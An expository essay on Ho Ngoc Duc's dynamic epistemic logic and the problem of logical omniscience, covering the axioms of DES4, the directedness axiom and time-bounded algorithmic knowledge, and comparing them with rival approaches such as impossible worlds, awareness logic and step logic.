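# Ho Ngoc Duc's dynamic epistemic logic and the problem of logical omniscience

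## What is logical omniscience, and why did Duc reject the usual repairs?

Epistemic logic is the formal logic of knowledge and belief. Its characteristic formula, K_i A, means "agent i knows that A", where the agent may be a person, a computer program or a robot. Philosophers and economists study it, and computer scientists use it to analyse distributed systems and specify software agents. In the standard versions, agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical truth and every logical consequence of whatever else they know. This is a problem because no real agent knows so much. In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), Ho Ngoc Duc proposed a logic in which an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference comes to know the conclusion only by reasoning to it. The case for such a large change rests mostly on the problems with smaller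 ones.

### Where omniscience comes from

The usual account of K_i A goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. A possible world is a complete and logically consistent way for things to be. Logicians call a world accessible to agent i if it fits everything i's information settles. Agent i knows A if A is true in every world accessible to i. For example, someone who has not looked outside does not know whether it is raining, because both rainy and dry worlds are accessible to them until they look and rule out one group.

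This account implies omniscience. Suppose i knows A, and B follows logically from A, meaning that no possible world makes A true and B false. Since A is true in every accessible world, B is too, so i knows B. i also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, illustrate the problem using Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture follows from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic, then on this account nobody can believe the axioms without also believing the conjecture.

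The same result falls out of the axioms, with no mention of worlds. The one that matters most is axiom K:

K_i(A → B) → (K_i A → K_i B)

In standard epistemic logic, an agent who knows A and knows that A implies B also knows B. But a tenant may know that the rent is overdue if today is the fourteenth, and know that today is the fourteenth, without having concluded that the rent is overdue.

Two well-known systems build on K. S4 adds axiom T (K_i A → A: what an agent knows is true) and axiom 4 (K_i A → K_i K_i A: an agent who knows something knows that she knows it). S5 adds axiom 5 as well, on which an agent who does not know something knows that she does not. Duc states the omniscience problem as the validity of three rules in these systems:

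- NEC, the necessitation rule: if A is a theorem, so is K_i A. With arithmetic in the background logic, 8,051 = 83 × 97 is a theorem, so every agent knows the factors of 8,051.
- MON, the monotony rule: if A → B is a theorem, so is K_i A → K_i B. The rules and printed clues of a sudoku entail the finished grid, so anyone who knows the rules and clues knows the solution.
- CGR, the congruence rule: if A ↔ B is a theorem, so is K_i A ↔ K_i B. "If not q, then not p" is equivalent to "not both p and not-q", so whoever knows one knows the other, though a first-year logic student may well need a minute to see it.

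Dropping T, 4 and 5 does not help, because even the weakest system with NEC and axiom K has the whole problem. The other two rules follow from these. If A → B is a theorem, NEC gives K_i(A → B), and axiom K then gives K_i A → K_i B. Applying this argument in both directions gives CGR.

### Two kinds of knowledge

One response is to keep the logic and change what K_i means. The computer scientist Hector Levesque drew the distinction for belief, in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Carried over to knowledge, it separates explicit knowledge, which the agent has now and can act on or report without further inference, from implicit knowledge, which is everything that follows from the explicit part. Implicit knowledge contains all its own consequences by definition, so omniscience about it is no defect. It is a useful notion, too. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and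 Logical Omniscience*, points out that it is the right one for asking what information an agent's state contains, or what the world would be like given what the agent knows. (Rasmussen is the Skipper of Bjerring and Skipper, under an earlier surname.)

Implicit knowledge is the wrong notion for predicting what agents will do. Duc's *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories* gives the example of a travelling salesman whose map and distances determine the shortest tour of the towns. The salesman knows the answer implicitly but cannot follow the route before working it out. Similarly, the rules of chess and the state of the board may determine a winning strategy, but this doesn't help a player who has only a few minutes to move and hasn't found it. Duc allows that a logic of implicit knowledge is adequate when problems are small or time is unlimited, because agents can then work out whatever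 they need. Other cases require a logic of explicit knowledge.

### Three repairs

Most attempts at such a logic make the agent a weaker reasoner, and three of them became standard.

The first repair restricts the agent's rules of inference. In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, Konolige (1984) represents an agent by a set of initial beliefs and a deduction process that derives consequences from them. The rules may be incomplete, so the agent may not believe a conclusion that needs a missing rule. This is a natural way to model a program with a knowledge base. But the agent still believes everything its rules can derive. If it has modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) and believes A and a chain of a thousand conditionals starting from A, it already believes the conclusion of the last one. Duc therefore counts the deduction model as a theory of implicit belief.

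A second repair keeps the definition of knowledge and adds worlds. Hintikka proposed it in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted in a 1989 collection), and Veikko Rantala developed it further. The added worlds break the laws of logic in ways the agent has not noticed. If one of them makes the Peano axioms true and some theorem of arithmetic false, and the agent cannot rule it out, then the agent knows the axioms without knowing the theorem. If any set of sentences counts as a world, an agent may know A and know B without knowing "A and B". Requiring the worlds to obey some weaker logic makes the agent omniscient about that logic instead. Duc finds this problem in Levesque's system, whose agents know all the theorems of a relevance logic, and in an earlier system of Duc's own, whose agents know all the theorems of a three-valued logic.

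The third repair, from Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), starts from the idea that one must be aware of a concept before one can have beliefs about it. Each agent has a set of sentences she is aware of, and she explicitly knows A when A is in that set and true in all accessible worlds. She does not explicitly know consequences outside the set. Logicians still work on this idea. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a more expressive logic in which Fagin and Halpern's can be embedded, with a sound and complete set of axioms. The awareness set can be arbitrary, in which case nothing follows from what an agent knows. But if being aware of a sentence means being aware of its parts, then an agent who knows A and A → B is aware of B and so knows B, which restores axiom K.

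### Duc's four objections

Duc grants that the deduction model, impossible worlds and awareness all technically avoid omniscience, and does not try to improve any of them. Duc has four objections to the strategy they share, which is to weaken the logic until it fits a limited reasoner.

Such a logic describes what an agent knows at a single moment but cannot describe how she comes to know more. Duc concedes that this is true of most epistemic logics, not only the weak ones. Second, the reasoners it defines are imaginary. Each weak system describes an agent who always thinks in one fixed pattern, whereas a real agent fits one system now, another later, and at some times none. Third, even very weak rules will be too strong for some agents. We can never safely conclude that an agent who knows the sentences in some set X also knows everything that even a very weak system derives from X. Rasmussen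 points out that someone may know two sentences and fail to know a conjunction that repeats them many times in nested brackets, although the only rule involved is "from A and B, infer A and B". Finally, a logic that allows for agents who cannot take the simplest step is too weak to be useful. We study an agent's knowledge in order to draw conclusions about what else she knows and what she will do, and such a logic supports hardly any of these conclusions.

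These objections are not equally strong. The second is a claim about how people and machines think, for which Duc offers no evidence, and a defender could answer that models ordinarily use ideal types. Duc's case rests mainly on the third and fourth, because answering one makes the other harder to answer. Adding a rule lets the logic predict more but makes it false of more agents, and removing a rule does the reverse. Duc calls this a dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance, in which the agent cannot draw even simple conclusions.

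A natural compromise is to let agents know the obvious consequences of what they know and miss the difficult ones. *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, a section of Duc's 2001 thesis, considers ways to draw that line. One could count a consequence as obvious if it has a proof of fewer than n steps, but the length of a proof depends on the proof system. One could allow only conclusions built from parts of the premises, but many of those are far from obvious. Rules that look harmless individually may also combine into a powerful system. Duc uses this dilemma to explain why designers of software agents kept using logics of implicit knowledge when logics of explicit knowledge were available. Given a choice between perfect reasoners and "complete idiots", they chose the perfect reasoners and hoped the description would be nearly right.

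### Why easy steps add up to omniscience

Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago have since given several versions of a proof that innocent rules add up to logical omniscience, as had been feared. The argument relies only on the fact that long proofs consist of short steps, so it doesn't require a theory of possible worlds.

An inference is easy, as the term is used here, if it takes one application of a simple rule. An agent who knows everything that follows by one easy inference from things she knows is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every consequence of what she knows, however remote. Standard logic has a complete set of simple rules, so any conclusion C that follows from premises she knows has a proof from those premises, a finite list in which each new line comes from earlier ones by one application of a rule. She knows the first new line because it is one easy step from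 the premises. She then knows the second because it is one easy step from the premises and the first line, and so on down to C. Any agent who is not omniscient therefore fails to know some easy consequence of what she knows.

The requirement can't be limited to sentences one step away from the agent's present knowledge, because once she knows those sentences, it applies to their easy consequences too.

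Impossible worlds and awareness sets do not avoid this, because a world or awareness set that contains every easy consequence of its contents contains every consequence. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* adds a sharper result for worlds that settle every sentence as true or false. Such a world is possible if it treats every negation and conditional correctly. An impossible one must therefore get some negation or conditional wrong, for instance by making A, A → B and not-B all true, which a single use of modus ponens exposes. Every impossible world of this kind is thus blatantly impossible, and excluding the blatantly impossible worlds leaves only possible ones, which brings back omniscience. The result does not rule out subtly impossible worlds that leave some sentences unsettled.

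How much of Duc's case does this prove? It rules out the compromise over obvious consequences, at least when "obvious" covers enough simple rules to make up a complete system. It does not touch a logic that closes knowledge under one or two rules and leaves out the rest, which is what Konolige's model permits. Against that, one still needs the third and fourth objections, that even one rule is too much for some agents and that a few rules predict too little. Rasmussen nevertheless reaches the same diagnosis as Duc about impossible worlds, awareness and worlds that obey a weaker logic. These approaches describe what an agent knows at the end of a more or less idealised stretch of reasoning and leave out the reasoning, and it is a limited ability to reason that makes real agents neither omniscient nor helpless. (Konolige's model is not among the targets: Rasmussen classes it as an early dynamic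 one.)

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts the collapse and tries to soften it. An epistemic oversight, in Jago's terms, is a failure to know some trivial consequence of what one knows. Every real agent has oversights, yet pointing to a particular one ("she knows that it is sunny and that the radio is on, but not that it is sunny and the radio is on") seems to accuse her of irrationality. Jago compares this to the puzzle of vague words. Taking three sweets from a box is not greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can say at which sweet greed begins. Similarly, an agent's knowledge ends somewhere along a long proof, but it is never determinate that it ends at a particular step. Jago constructs formal models and proves that, in them, if A follows trivially from things an agent determinately knows, then it is not determinate that she fails to know A. Since one may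 assert only what is determinate, nobody is entitled to attribute a particular oversight.

Bjerring and Skipper answer with a very simple machine. It believes only p1, "if p1 then p2", "if p2 then p3" and so on, and it can apply modus ponens only once. The machine is not omniscient, so it must overlook some trivial consequence of its beliefs, and the only one is p2. It therefore seems perfectly determinate that the machine fails to believe p2.

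Whether this refutes Jago depends on what believing means. Jago uses a broad notion, on which an agent believes whatever she would agree to if asked while paying attention. By that test, the machine arguably believes p2 already. On the narrower notion of explicit knowledge, which Duc wants for explaining action, the counterexample looks sound. The broad notion also doesn't explain why the machine can answer yes at once when asked whether p2 is true, and neither does calling its earlier state indeterminate. Bjerring and Skipper offer the simpler explanation that the question prompts the inference, and the machine comes to believe p2 only after that one step of reasoning.

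## How does Duc's logic tie knowledge to acts of reasoning?

Duc treats every inference as a step the agent has to take, like the step Bjerring and Skipper's machine takes before it believes p2. For Duc, knowing a law of logic such as modus ponens is an ability to draw new conclusions from what one already knows, since the law states no fact about the world. Standard epistemic logic represents this ability as a closure condition, so that anyone who knows the premises of a rule also knows its conclusion. Duc represents it as an action, and until the agent performs that action, we can't assume that she knows the conclusion, however obvious it looks. Duc treats logical axioms the same way, since an axiom is in effect a rule with no premises. Nobody has every axiom in mind all the time, but an agent can recall one when she needs it.

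The idea predates the 1997 paper. Duc (1995), in *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance on a dilemma of epistemic logic*, proposed to "temporalize" epistemic logic and presented the result as a logic of explicit belief. Duc (1996), in *Reasoning about rational, but not logically omniscient agents (extended abstract)*, gave a short version under the title of the later full paper.

### Rules as actions

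To write the idea down, Duc borrows from dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about what programs do. For each rule R, ⟨R_i⟩A means that A holds after some use of R by agent i, and [R_i]A means that A holds after every use. The difference matters because an agent who knows several conditionals can apply modus ponens in several ways, and perhaps only one of them leads to B. Her command of modus ponens (MP for short) becomes:

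K_i A ∧ K_i(A → B) → ⟨MP_i⟩K_i B

Duc's worked example starts with an agent who knows the single sentence A ∧ (A → B). Standard systems let us conclude straight away that she knows A ∧ B. In Duc's version she gets there in three steps:

1. Conjunction elimination (CE) splits the sentence into A and A → B.
2. Modus ponens takes these two and yields B.
3. Conjunction introduction (CI) joins A and B into A ∧ B.

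The right theorem is therefore not K_i(A ∧ (A → B)) → K_i(A ∧ B) but

K_i(A ∧ (A → B)) → ⟨CE; MP; CI⟩_i K_i(A ∧ B)

where the semicolons mean "and then". The recipe is general. Take any proof of B from A and list its rules in order. An agent who knows A can come to know B by applying them in that order. This assumes that she has a decent memory, though. If she forgets A as soon as she has used it in step 2, she has nothing to join to B in step 3.

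### One operator for any course of thought

Duc decided against building the whole logic from named steps for three reasons. The same logic has many equivalent sets of axioms and rules, so any choice of basic steps would be arbitrary. The system would also contain all of dynamic logic, which would make it unwieldy. Finally, we usually care only about what an agent knows after reasoning, not which steps she took.

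Duc therefore introduced a single action, F_i. Agent i performs it by taking a finite number of basic steps, at least one, and may choose any basic step each time. In the notation of dynamic logic, F_i is (r_1 ∪ … ∪ r_n)⁺, where r_1 to r_n are the agent's basic steps, ∪ means choice and ⁺ means repetition one or more times. Duc calls this a course of thought. ⟨F_i⟩A means that A holds after some course of thought by i, and [F_i]A means that A holds after every one. The F stands for "future", because the two operators obey the laws that temporal logic has for "at some future time" and "at every future time". This time is private to the agent and passes only as she reasons.

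The worked example now shortens to K_i(A ∧ (A → B)) → ⟨F_i⟩K_i(A ∧ B). This is easier to handle, but Rasmussen points out that it no longer shows which rules the agent used, in what order, or how much effort this took. The formula ⟨F_i⟩K_i B is true whether the agent needs one more step to reach B or a billion.

Rasmussen also objects that Duc's logic can't describe agents who can use some inference rules but not others. This seems too strong, because Duc expects people to add and drop axioms to suit the agents they are studying. An agent who can take conjunctions apart but can't use modus ponens would need different axioms from the ones below. But no choice of axioms makes it possible to express the individual reasoning steps, because the language no longer has names for them.

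### The axioms of DES4

Duc's main system is DES4, short for Dynamic-Epistemic S4. It begins with ordinary propositional logic:

- PC1: A → (B → A)
- PC2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- PC3: (¬B → ¬A) → (A → B)

Together with modus ponens (rule R1), these prove every tautology. They are laws for whoever is reasoning about the agents, and they don't imply that the agents know them.

Next come two axioms and a rule for transitive time:

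- TL1: [F_i](A → B) → ([F_i]A → [F_i]B). If A → B holds after every course of thought, and A does too, then so does B.
- TL2: [F_i]A → [F_i][F_i]A. One course of thought followed by another is itself a course of thought.
- R2: if A is a theorem, so is [F_i]A. Theorems still hold after any amount of thinking.

TL1 and R2 have the same form as axiom K and the necessitation rule, but they don't make the agent logically omniscient, because [F_i] concerns what is true after she has thought, not what she knows.

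The remaining axioms connect knowledge with reasoning:

- DE1: K_i A ∧ K_i(A → B) → ⟨F_i⟩K_i B. The agent can use modus ponens.
- DE2: K_i A → A. What she knows is true.
- DE3: K_i A → [F_i]K_i A, if A is persistent (see below). She doesn't forget what she knows while she reasons.
- DE4 to DE6: ⟨F_i⟩K_i A, where A is any instance of PC1 (for DE4), PC2 (for DE5) or PC3 (for DE6). She can come to know any axiom of propositional logic.
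- DE7: ⟨F_i⟩K_i(K_i A → A). She can come to trust her own knowledge, in the sense of knowing that if she knows A, then A is true.
- DE8: K_i A → ⟨F_i⟩K_i K_i A, if A is persistent. If she knows something, she can come to know that she knows it.

DE1 is axiom K with one operator added, and most of Duc's solution lies in that addition.

### Which knowledge persists

A sentence is persistent if, once true, it stays true while the agent thinks. "It is now noon" is not persistent because time passes, and Duc excludes such sentences from the language. "Agent i does not know B" is not persistent either, because i might come to know B by thinking. Duc counts objective formulas, which contain no knowledge operator, as persistent, along with any formula built from them using "and", "or" and "agent i knows that".

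Suppose a student knows that she doesn't know B. Without the restriction, DE3 would imply that she still knows this after every course of thought, and by DE2 it would still be true. Knowing that she doesn't know B would therefore be enough to prevent her from ever working it out.

Negative introspection has a similar problem. The dynamic version of axiom 5 would be ¬K_i A → ⟨F_i⟩K_i ¬K_i A, meaning that an agent who doesn't know A can come to know that she doesn't. But she may come to know A while she reflects. If A is the next thing she will work out, whatever else she thinks about, then "I don't know A" is false at every later moment, so she can never come to know it. She can only learn that she *didn't* know A earlier. Duc says that an axiom with dates would be perfectly reasonable: if an agent doesn't know A at time t, she knows at t+1 that she didn't know it at t. DES4 has no dates,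 so it has no such axiom. With positive introspection, the agent also learns about her earlier knowledge, but persistence avoids the problem because if she knew A earlier, she still knows it.

Duc also forbids ⟨F_i⟩ inside K_i. The sentence "A will be true after some course of thought" implicitly refers to a later time, so its truth can change as thinking proceeds, and Duc sets such sentences aside as a complication. As a result, K_i⟨F_i⟩K_i B isn't a formula. DES4 can express that an agent could solve a problem by thinking about it, but not that she knows she could, which she would want to know before deciding whether to try.

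Even with these restrictions, persistence is a large idealisation. Rasmussen, whose own logic has a similar axiom, says that it requires an infallible memory and a world that does not change while the agent reasons, and grants that both are often implausible. But some such assumption is hard to avoid, because an agent who could lose her premises at any moment might never complete an inference.

### What the system proves

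Duc first proves that DES4 is consistent, meaning that no contradiction is a theorem. Deleting every K_i and ⟨F_i⟩ turns each axiom into a tautology (DE1, for example, becomes A ∧ (A → B) → B). After the deletion, the rules lead only from tautologies to tautologies, so every theorem becomes a tautology too. A ∧ ¬A does not, so it isn't a theorem.

This proof is sound, but it shows only that DES4 is consistent. Deleting K_i treats "i knows A" and "A" as equivalent, as if the agent knew every truth. Such an agent satisfies all of Duc's axioms, and the same method proves that S5 is consistent. DES4 therefore allows agents to be omniscient, but Duc needs only that it not require omniscience.

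Theorem 7 of the 1997 paper states that the rules NEC, MON and CGR are not derivable in DES4, and neither are ten closure principles, including axiom K and the principles K_i(A ∧ B) → K_i A and K_i A → K_i(A ∨ B). At a given moment, an agent's knowledge need not be closed under any rule except trivial ones such as "from A, infer A", and she may know no logical truths. Duc omits the proof, remarking that suitable interpretations are easy to construct.

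One way to construct them is to picture what an agent knows as a growing list of sentences. Suppose that p and q are both true, and that the list develops like this:

- Stage 0: p, p → q
- Stage 1: p, p → q, q
- Stage 2: p, p → q, q, q → (p → q)

The agent adds q to her list by modus ponens, then adds an instance of PC1, and keeps going. She never removes anything, and she eventually takes every step the axioms allow. At any stage, K_i A is true if A is on the list, and ⟨F_i⟩A is true if A is true at some later stage.

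At stage 0 the agent knows p and p → q but does not know q, so K_i(p → q) → (K_i p → K_i q), an instance of axiom K, is false. The corresponding instance of DE1, K_i p ∧ K_i(p → q) → ⟨F_i⟩K_i q, is true, because q is on the list at stage 1. The rule NEC also fails at stage 0, because the tautology p → p isn't on the list. The rules MON and CGR fail there because p is on the list but the equivalent formula ¬¬p isn't. Other starting lists provide counterexamples to other principles. For instance, an agent who starts with only p ∧ q knows a conjunction without knowing either half.

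So much for omniscience. For the opposite fault, logical ignorance, Duc has Theorem 8, which concerns objective formulas and consists of two rules:

- R3: if A is a theorem of propositional logic, then ⟨F_i⟩K_i A is a theorem of DES4.
- R4: if A → B is a theorem of propositional logic, then K_i A → ⟨F_i⟩K_i B is a theorem of DES4.

R3 replaces necessitation and R4 replaces monotony. The agent can come to know every propositional theorem and every propositional consequence of what she knows. Each of these sentences appears at some stage in the list, but no stage contains them all.

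Duc proves R3 by working through the proof of A line by line. If A is an axiom, the result follows from DE4, DE5 or DE6. Otherwise A comes by modus ponens from two earlier lines, B and B → A, and we may assume that the agent can come to know each of these. But she might come to know them by different courses of thought, since thinking can branch. In *Axioms for dynamic-epistemic logic*, part of the 2001 thesis, Duc gives the example of an agent who could apply either of two rules and would end up knowing different things. However, ⟨F_i⟩K_i B is a theorem, so by R2 it holds after every course of thought. The agent can therefore come to know B → A first and then B, without forgetting B → A. One use of DE1 then lets her come to know A.

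For sentences that aren't theorems, an agent might be able to come to know A by one line of thought and A → B by another without being able to come to know B. *Systems with the directedness axiom* (2001), also from the thesis, rules this out by adding an axiom, ⟨F_i⟩[F_i]A → [F_i]⟨F_i⟩A, under which any two lines of thought can eventually merge. DES4 doesn't include this axiom.

A short proof from the 1997 paper shows how the parts work together. Suppose that i knows A and knows B, both objective. Duc shows that she can come to know A ∧ B:

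1. By DE3, she will still know A and B after any course of thought.
2. A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is a tautology, so by R3 there is a course of thought after which she knows it.
3. She then knows this tautology and A, so by DE1 she can go on to know B → (A ∧ B).
4. She still knows B, so by DE1 again she can go on to know A ∧ B.
5. By TL2, these courses of thought, taken one after another, count as one. So ⟨F_i⟩K_i(A ∧ B).

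A person who knows A and knows B normally just puts them together, but in the proof she gets there through a tautology that itself takes many lines to derive from axioms PC1 to PC3. Rasmussen objects on these grounds that Duc's agents reason from a logician's axioms instead of applying natural rules of inference. The objection is fair to the proof but matters less for the result, since ⟨F_i⟩K_i(A ∧ B) only requires that some course of thought leads to A ∧ B, and that course may well be more natural than the one in the proof.

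Bjerring and Jago's collapse argument, that easy steps add up to omniscience, can also be made in DES4, but its conclusion is harmless. Each step of a long proof adds another ⟨F_i⟩, and TL2 merges them into one. The result is that the agent can come to know C (⟨F_i⟩K_i C), not that the agent already knows it (K_i C).

DES4 also implies that every course of thought can be followed by another, a consequence Duc does not discuss. By DE4, there is some course of thought after which the agent knows a given instance of PC1. Applying R2 to DE4 gives [F_i]⟨F_i⟩K_i(A → (B → A)), so there is also such a course of thought after every course of thought. The list can therefore never permanently stop growing, and no agent runs out of time, gets tired or dies. In Duc's informal explanation of the system, the agent reaches a conclusion only if she has enough time and memory. The axioms omit this condition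 and assume that she has enough. Duc's later work on time limits tries to restore the condition.

### The other dynamic epistemic logic

"Dynamic epistemic logic" usually refers to a different field from Duc's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) defines as the study of modal logics of model change. Its basic example is the logic of public announcements, which goes back to work by Jan Plaza in 1989. According to Plaza's *Dynamic epistemic logics*, the aim of that work was to describe how knowledge changes when agents communicate. In this logic, [A!]B means that B holds after a truthful public announcement of A. The announcement removes every possible world in which A is false. Knowledge is still truth in all the accessible worlds that remain, so agents are as omniscient after the announcement as before.

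A standard example is the puzzle of the muddy children. Two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks any child who knows whether she is muddy to step forward. Nobody moves. When he asks again, both muddy children step forward. Each sees one muddy face and reasons that, if she were clean, the other muddy child would have seen no mud and stepped forward the first time.

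This solution works only if the children draw every conclusion immediately and can count on one another to do so. If they reasoned as Duc's agents do, a child who stayed put might not have finished thinking, so the others could infer nothing from the child's staying put. Duc makes a related criticism of work by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer on actions that change beliefs. Their agents move from one logically closed set of beliefs to another, so Duc regards the work as a theory of how information changes, not how knowledge changes.

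The two kinds of logic differ most over logical truths. In public announcement logic, nobody learns anything from the announcement of a tautology, because a tautology is true in every world and so announcing it removes none. In DES4, an agent can come to know a tautology she didn't know before, without anyone telling her anything.

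## What does the logic leave out, and how have Duc and others filled the gaps?

DES4 can describe an agent as able to reach a conclusion, but it does not specify which steps she needs, how long they take, or whether taking them would stop her from working out something else. Duc deals with the last two questions in his doctoral thesis, *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (2001). Other logicians have since worked on which steps are needed and on finding a semantics for the system.

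### Lines of thought that never meet

DES4 allows for cases like that of an exam candidate who has time for only one of two problems. If she does the first, she will know A, and if she does the second, she will know A → B. She can't come to know B, because she never has both premises together.

Duc nevertheless finds it attractive to assume that lines of thought can always merge. *Axioms for dynamic-epistemic logic* argues that an agent who has worked out one thing can then work out the other and know both, whichever she starts with, provided that whatever she needs for the second is still available. The directedness axiom, ⟨F_i⟩[F_i]A → [F_i]⟨F_i⟩A, expresses this. If some course of thought would make A true from then on, she can still make A true whatever she thinks about first.

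With this axiom, an agent who can come to know each of A and A → B, both objective, can also come to know B:

1. The agent can come to know A, and by persistence she will then go on knowing it. So ⟨F_i⟩[F_i]K_i A.
2. By directedness, she can still come to know A after any other course of thought. So [F_i]⟨F_i⟩K_i A.
3. One of those other courses leads her to know A → B. From there she can go on to work out A, and by persistence she still knows A → B when she gets there.
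4. She now knows both premises, so by DE1 she can come to know B.

In *Systems of dynamic-epistemic logic*, Duc keeps directedness optional and marks the systems that include it with an asterisk. The simplest is DEK\*, which drops the axioms about truth and introspection. *Systems with the directedness axiom* relates DEK\* to the weakest standard epistemic logic, the one with just NEC and axiom K. Take any formula without nested knowledge operators and write ⟨F_i⟩ in front of each K_i. The new formula is a theorem of DEK\* exactly when the old one is a theorem of the standard logic. (One half of this is easy to check. Deleting every ⟨F_i⟩ and [F_i] turns each axiom of DEK\* into a theorem of the standard logic.)

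So standard epistemic logic correctly describes what Duc's agents could come to know, and logical omniscience returns as the ability to come to know any logical consequence of what they know. This result depends on the proviso in Duc's argument. The exam candidate violates it, since working on one problem uses up the time she needed for the other. Directedness suits agents with unlimited time and memory, but omniscience was least troublesome for those agents already.

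### Putting a number on "eventually"

In *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, another section of the thesis, Duc points out that the dynamic logic can express that one agent always learns something before another does, but not that an agent can solve a problem within a given time. A chess player with three minutes left, for example, needs to know what she can work out in three minutes. The logic also can't express that agent 1 knows what agent 2 could work out, because K_1⟨F_2⟩K_2 A is not a formula.

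Duc had already proposed a remedy in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*. The new formula K_i^n A means that agent i can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time if someone asks her about A. Duc calls this algorithmic knowledge. It describes what the agent can do, not what she will do, since she has no reason to spend time on A if nobody asks. Deriving an answer can include looking A up in a reference book or asking an expert.

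The word "reliably" rules out success by luck. Duc observes that hitting a target a kilometre away by luck doesn't show that a shooter is able to hit it. Similarly, an agent with many algorithms may happen to pick the one that quickly yields A, when another would have run for years or never stopped. That lucky choice is enough to make ⟨F_i⟩K_i A true, because the formula requires only that some course of thought leads to A. For K_i^n A, the agent must be able to pick a suitable procedure herself.

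The basic logic, LAK0, consists of propositional logic, the arithmetic of addition, modus ponens and three principles:

- KA1: ∃x K_i^x A ∧ ∃y K_i^y(A → B) → ∃z K_i^z B. If she can derive A in some finite time, and A → B in some finite time, she can derive B in some finite time.
- KA2: K_i^x A → K_i^y A, whenever x < y. If x units are enough, so are more.
- KR: if A is a theorem, so is ∃x K_i^x A. She can derive every theorem in some finite time.

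K_i^0 A now expresses explicit knowledge, which the agent has without further work. ∃x K_i^x A can express implicit knowledge, which she can derive given enough time. KA1 and KR are axiom K and the necessitation rule for implicit knowledge in this sense, so it is closed under logical consequence. Explicit knowledge isn't closed under any inference rule. LAK0 is consistent with an agent who explicitly knows A and A → B but not B, and even with one who explicitly knows nothing.

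KA1 also assumes that an agent can combine separate lines of thought. Duc argues that if x units are enough for one premise and y for the other, then x + y are enough for both. This assumes that the agent remembers the first premise while she works on the second. Duc considers LAK0 more realistic than the earlier system because KA2 doesn't require knowledge to persist, but his argument for KA1 still requires it to persist for a short time.

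### Working out what others can't yet know

LAK0 doesn't give any values for n. Duc wants to get them from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose an agent's explicit knowledge is a list of sentences of total length m, and someone asks whether a sentence of length l follows from it by propositional logic. She can go through the ways of assigning true or false to the atomic sentences and check that the sentence is true whenever everything on her list is true. Duc counts at most 2^l assignments and concludes that she needs about c·P(m)·2^l units of time, where P is a polynomial and c depends on her speed.

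That count is too low, because the assignments must also cover atomic sentences that are on her list but not in the query. If the list contains a hundred atomic sentences and the query is one of them, 2^99 assignments make the query false, but Duc's formula gives only two. The method still works if the exponent is the number of atomic sentences in the list and the query together.

Duc's account of reasoning about others has a more serious problem. Duc proposes that, if A follows from what i knows and agent k knows what i knows, then k can quickly conclude that i could derive A within t units, just by estimating the problem's difficulty. But anyone who concludes that i could correctly derive A has learned that A follows, and an estimate of difficulty can't reveal that. The estimate shows only that i could find out within t units *whether* A follows.

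Estimates of difficulty are more reliable when they are used to show what an agent cannot yet know. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but decrypting it easily requires a secret key. An eavesdropper without the secret key could in principle infer the message from public information, but we send it anyway because we expect the inference to take far too long. Standard epistemic logic can't represent this, since its eavesdropper already knows everything that follows from the public information. In Duc's logic, if agent i needs at least 1,000 units of time to derive A, one may add ¬K_i^n A for every n below 1,000. However, the minimum times have to come from outside the logic, and nobody has proved that fast decryption is impossible for the public-key systems in use. An agent can also reason this way about her own problems and look for a good plan if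 she can't compute the best one before the deadline.

### Two rival treatments of time and computation

Step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Donald Perlis and colleagues developed and later renamed active logic, also records when an agent knows something. If she knows the premises of a rule at one moment, she knows the conclusion at the next. Duc objects that she would need unlimited memory and unlimited parallel processing, because she must draw every available conclusion at once. Even if conjunction is her only rule, an agent who starts with ten atomic sentences and at each step joins every ordered pair of sentences she knows, including each sentence with itself, has 110 sentences after one step, 12,110 after two and more than 146 million after three.

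Duc also objects that in step logic an agent knows every provable consequence of her knowledge one step later, however long the proof. Rasmussen describes a step in active logic as a single use of an inference rule, so on that description long proofs take many steps. The objection about memory and parallel processing still applies to any version in which the agent draws all the available conclusions. Duc's K_i^n A avoids that objection because it concerns one question at a time.

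Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi used the name "algorithmic knowledge" in 1994 for something different. Their agent has some data and an algorithm that always stops with "yes", "no" or "?", and she knows A if the algorithm would answer "yes" to A. If it sometimes answers "?", she need not be omniscient. Duc's first criticism is that the agent can't act on the answer until the algorithm has finished, so her knowledge is a kind of implicit knowledge. If the algorithm is always right and never answers "?", algorithmic knowledge coincides with ordinary implicit knowledge. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Duc's own ∃x K_i^x A. His approach differs from theirs by adding a time limit.

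The other criticism is that Halpern, Moses and Vardi allow so many algorithms that no substantive principle about knowledge holds for all of them. An algorithm might answer "yes" to A and to A → B but "?" to B, or answer "?" to everything. Duc gets general principles such as KA1 by assuming that agents are competent reasoners. His logic is better than theirs for predicting what a competent agent will be able to work out, but worse for describing a particular program, including a badly designed one.

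### Models made of sentences

The 1997 paper has axioms but no semantics, an independent account of when its formulas are true. Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina supplied one in *The Dynamics of Syntactic Knowledge* (2007). Their models treat knowledge syntactically, as the set of sentences an agent knows at a given moment, and reasoning takes her from one set to another. The growing list used earlier to show that NEC fails in DES4 is a simple example of this approach. Rasmussen reports that, for their framework, Duc's logic is both sound (every theorem is true in all the relevant models) and complete (every formula true in all of them is a theorem).

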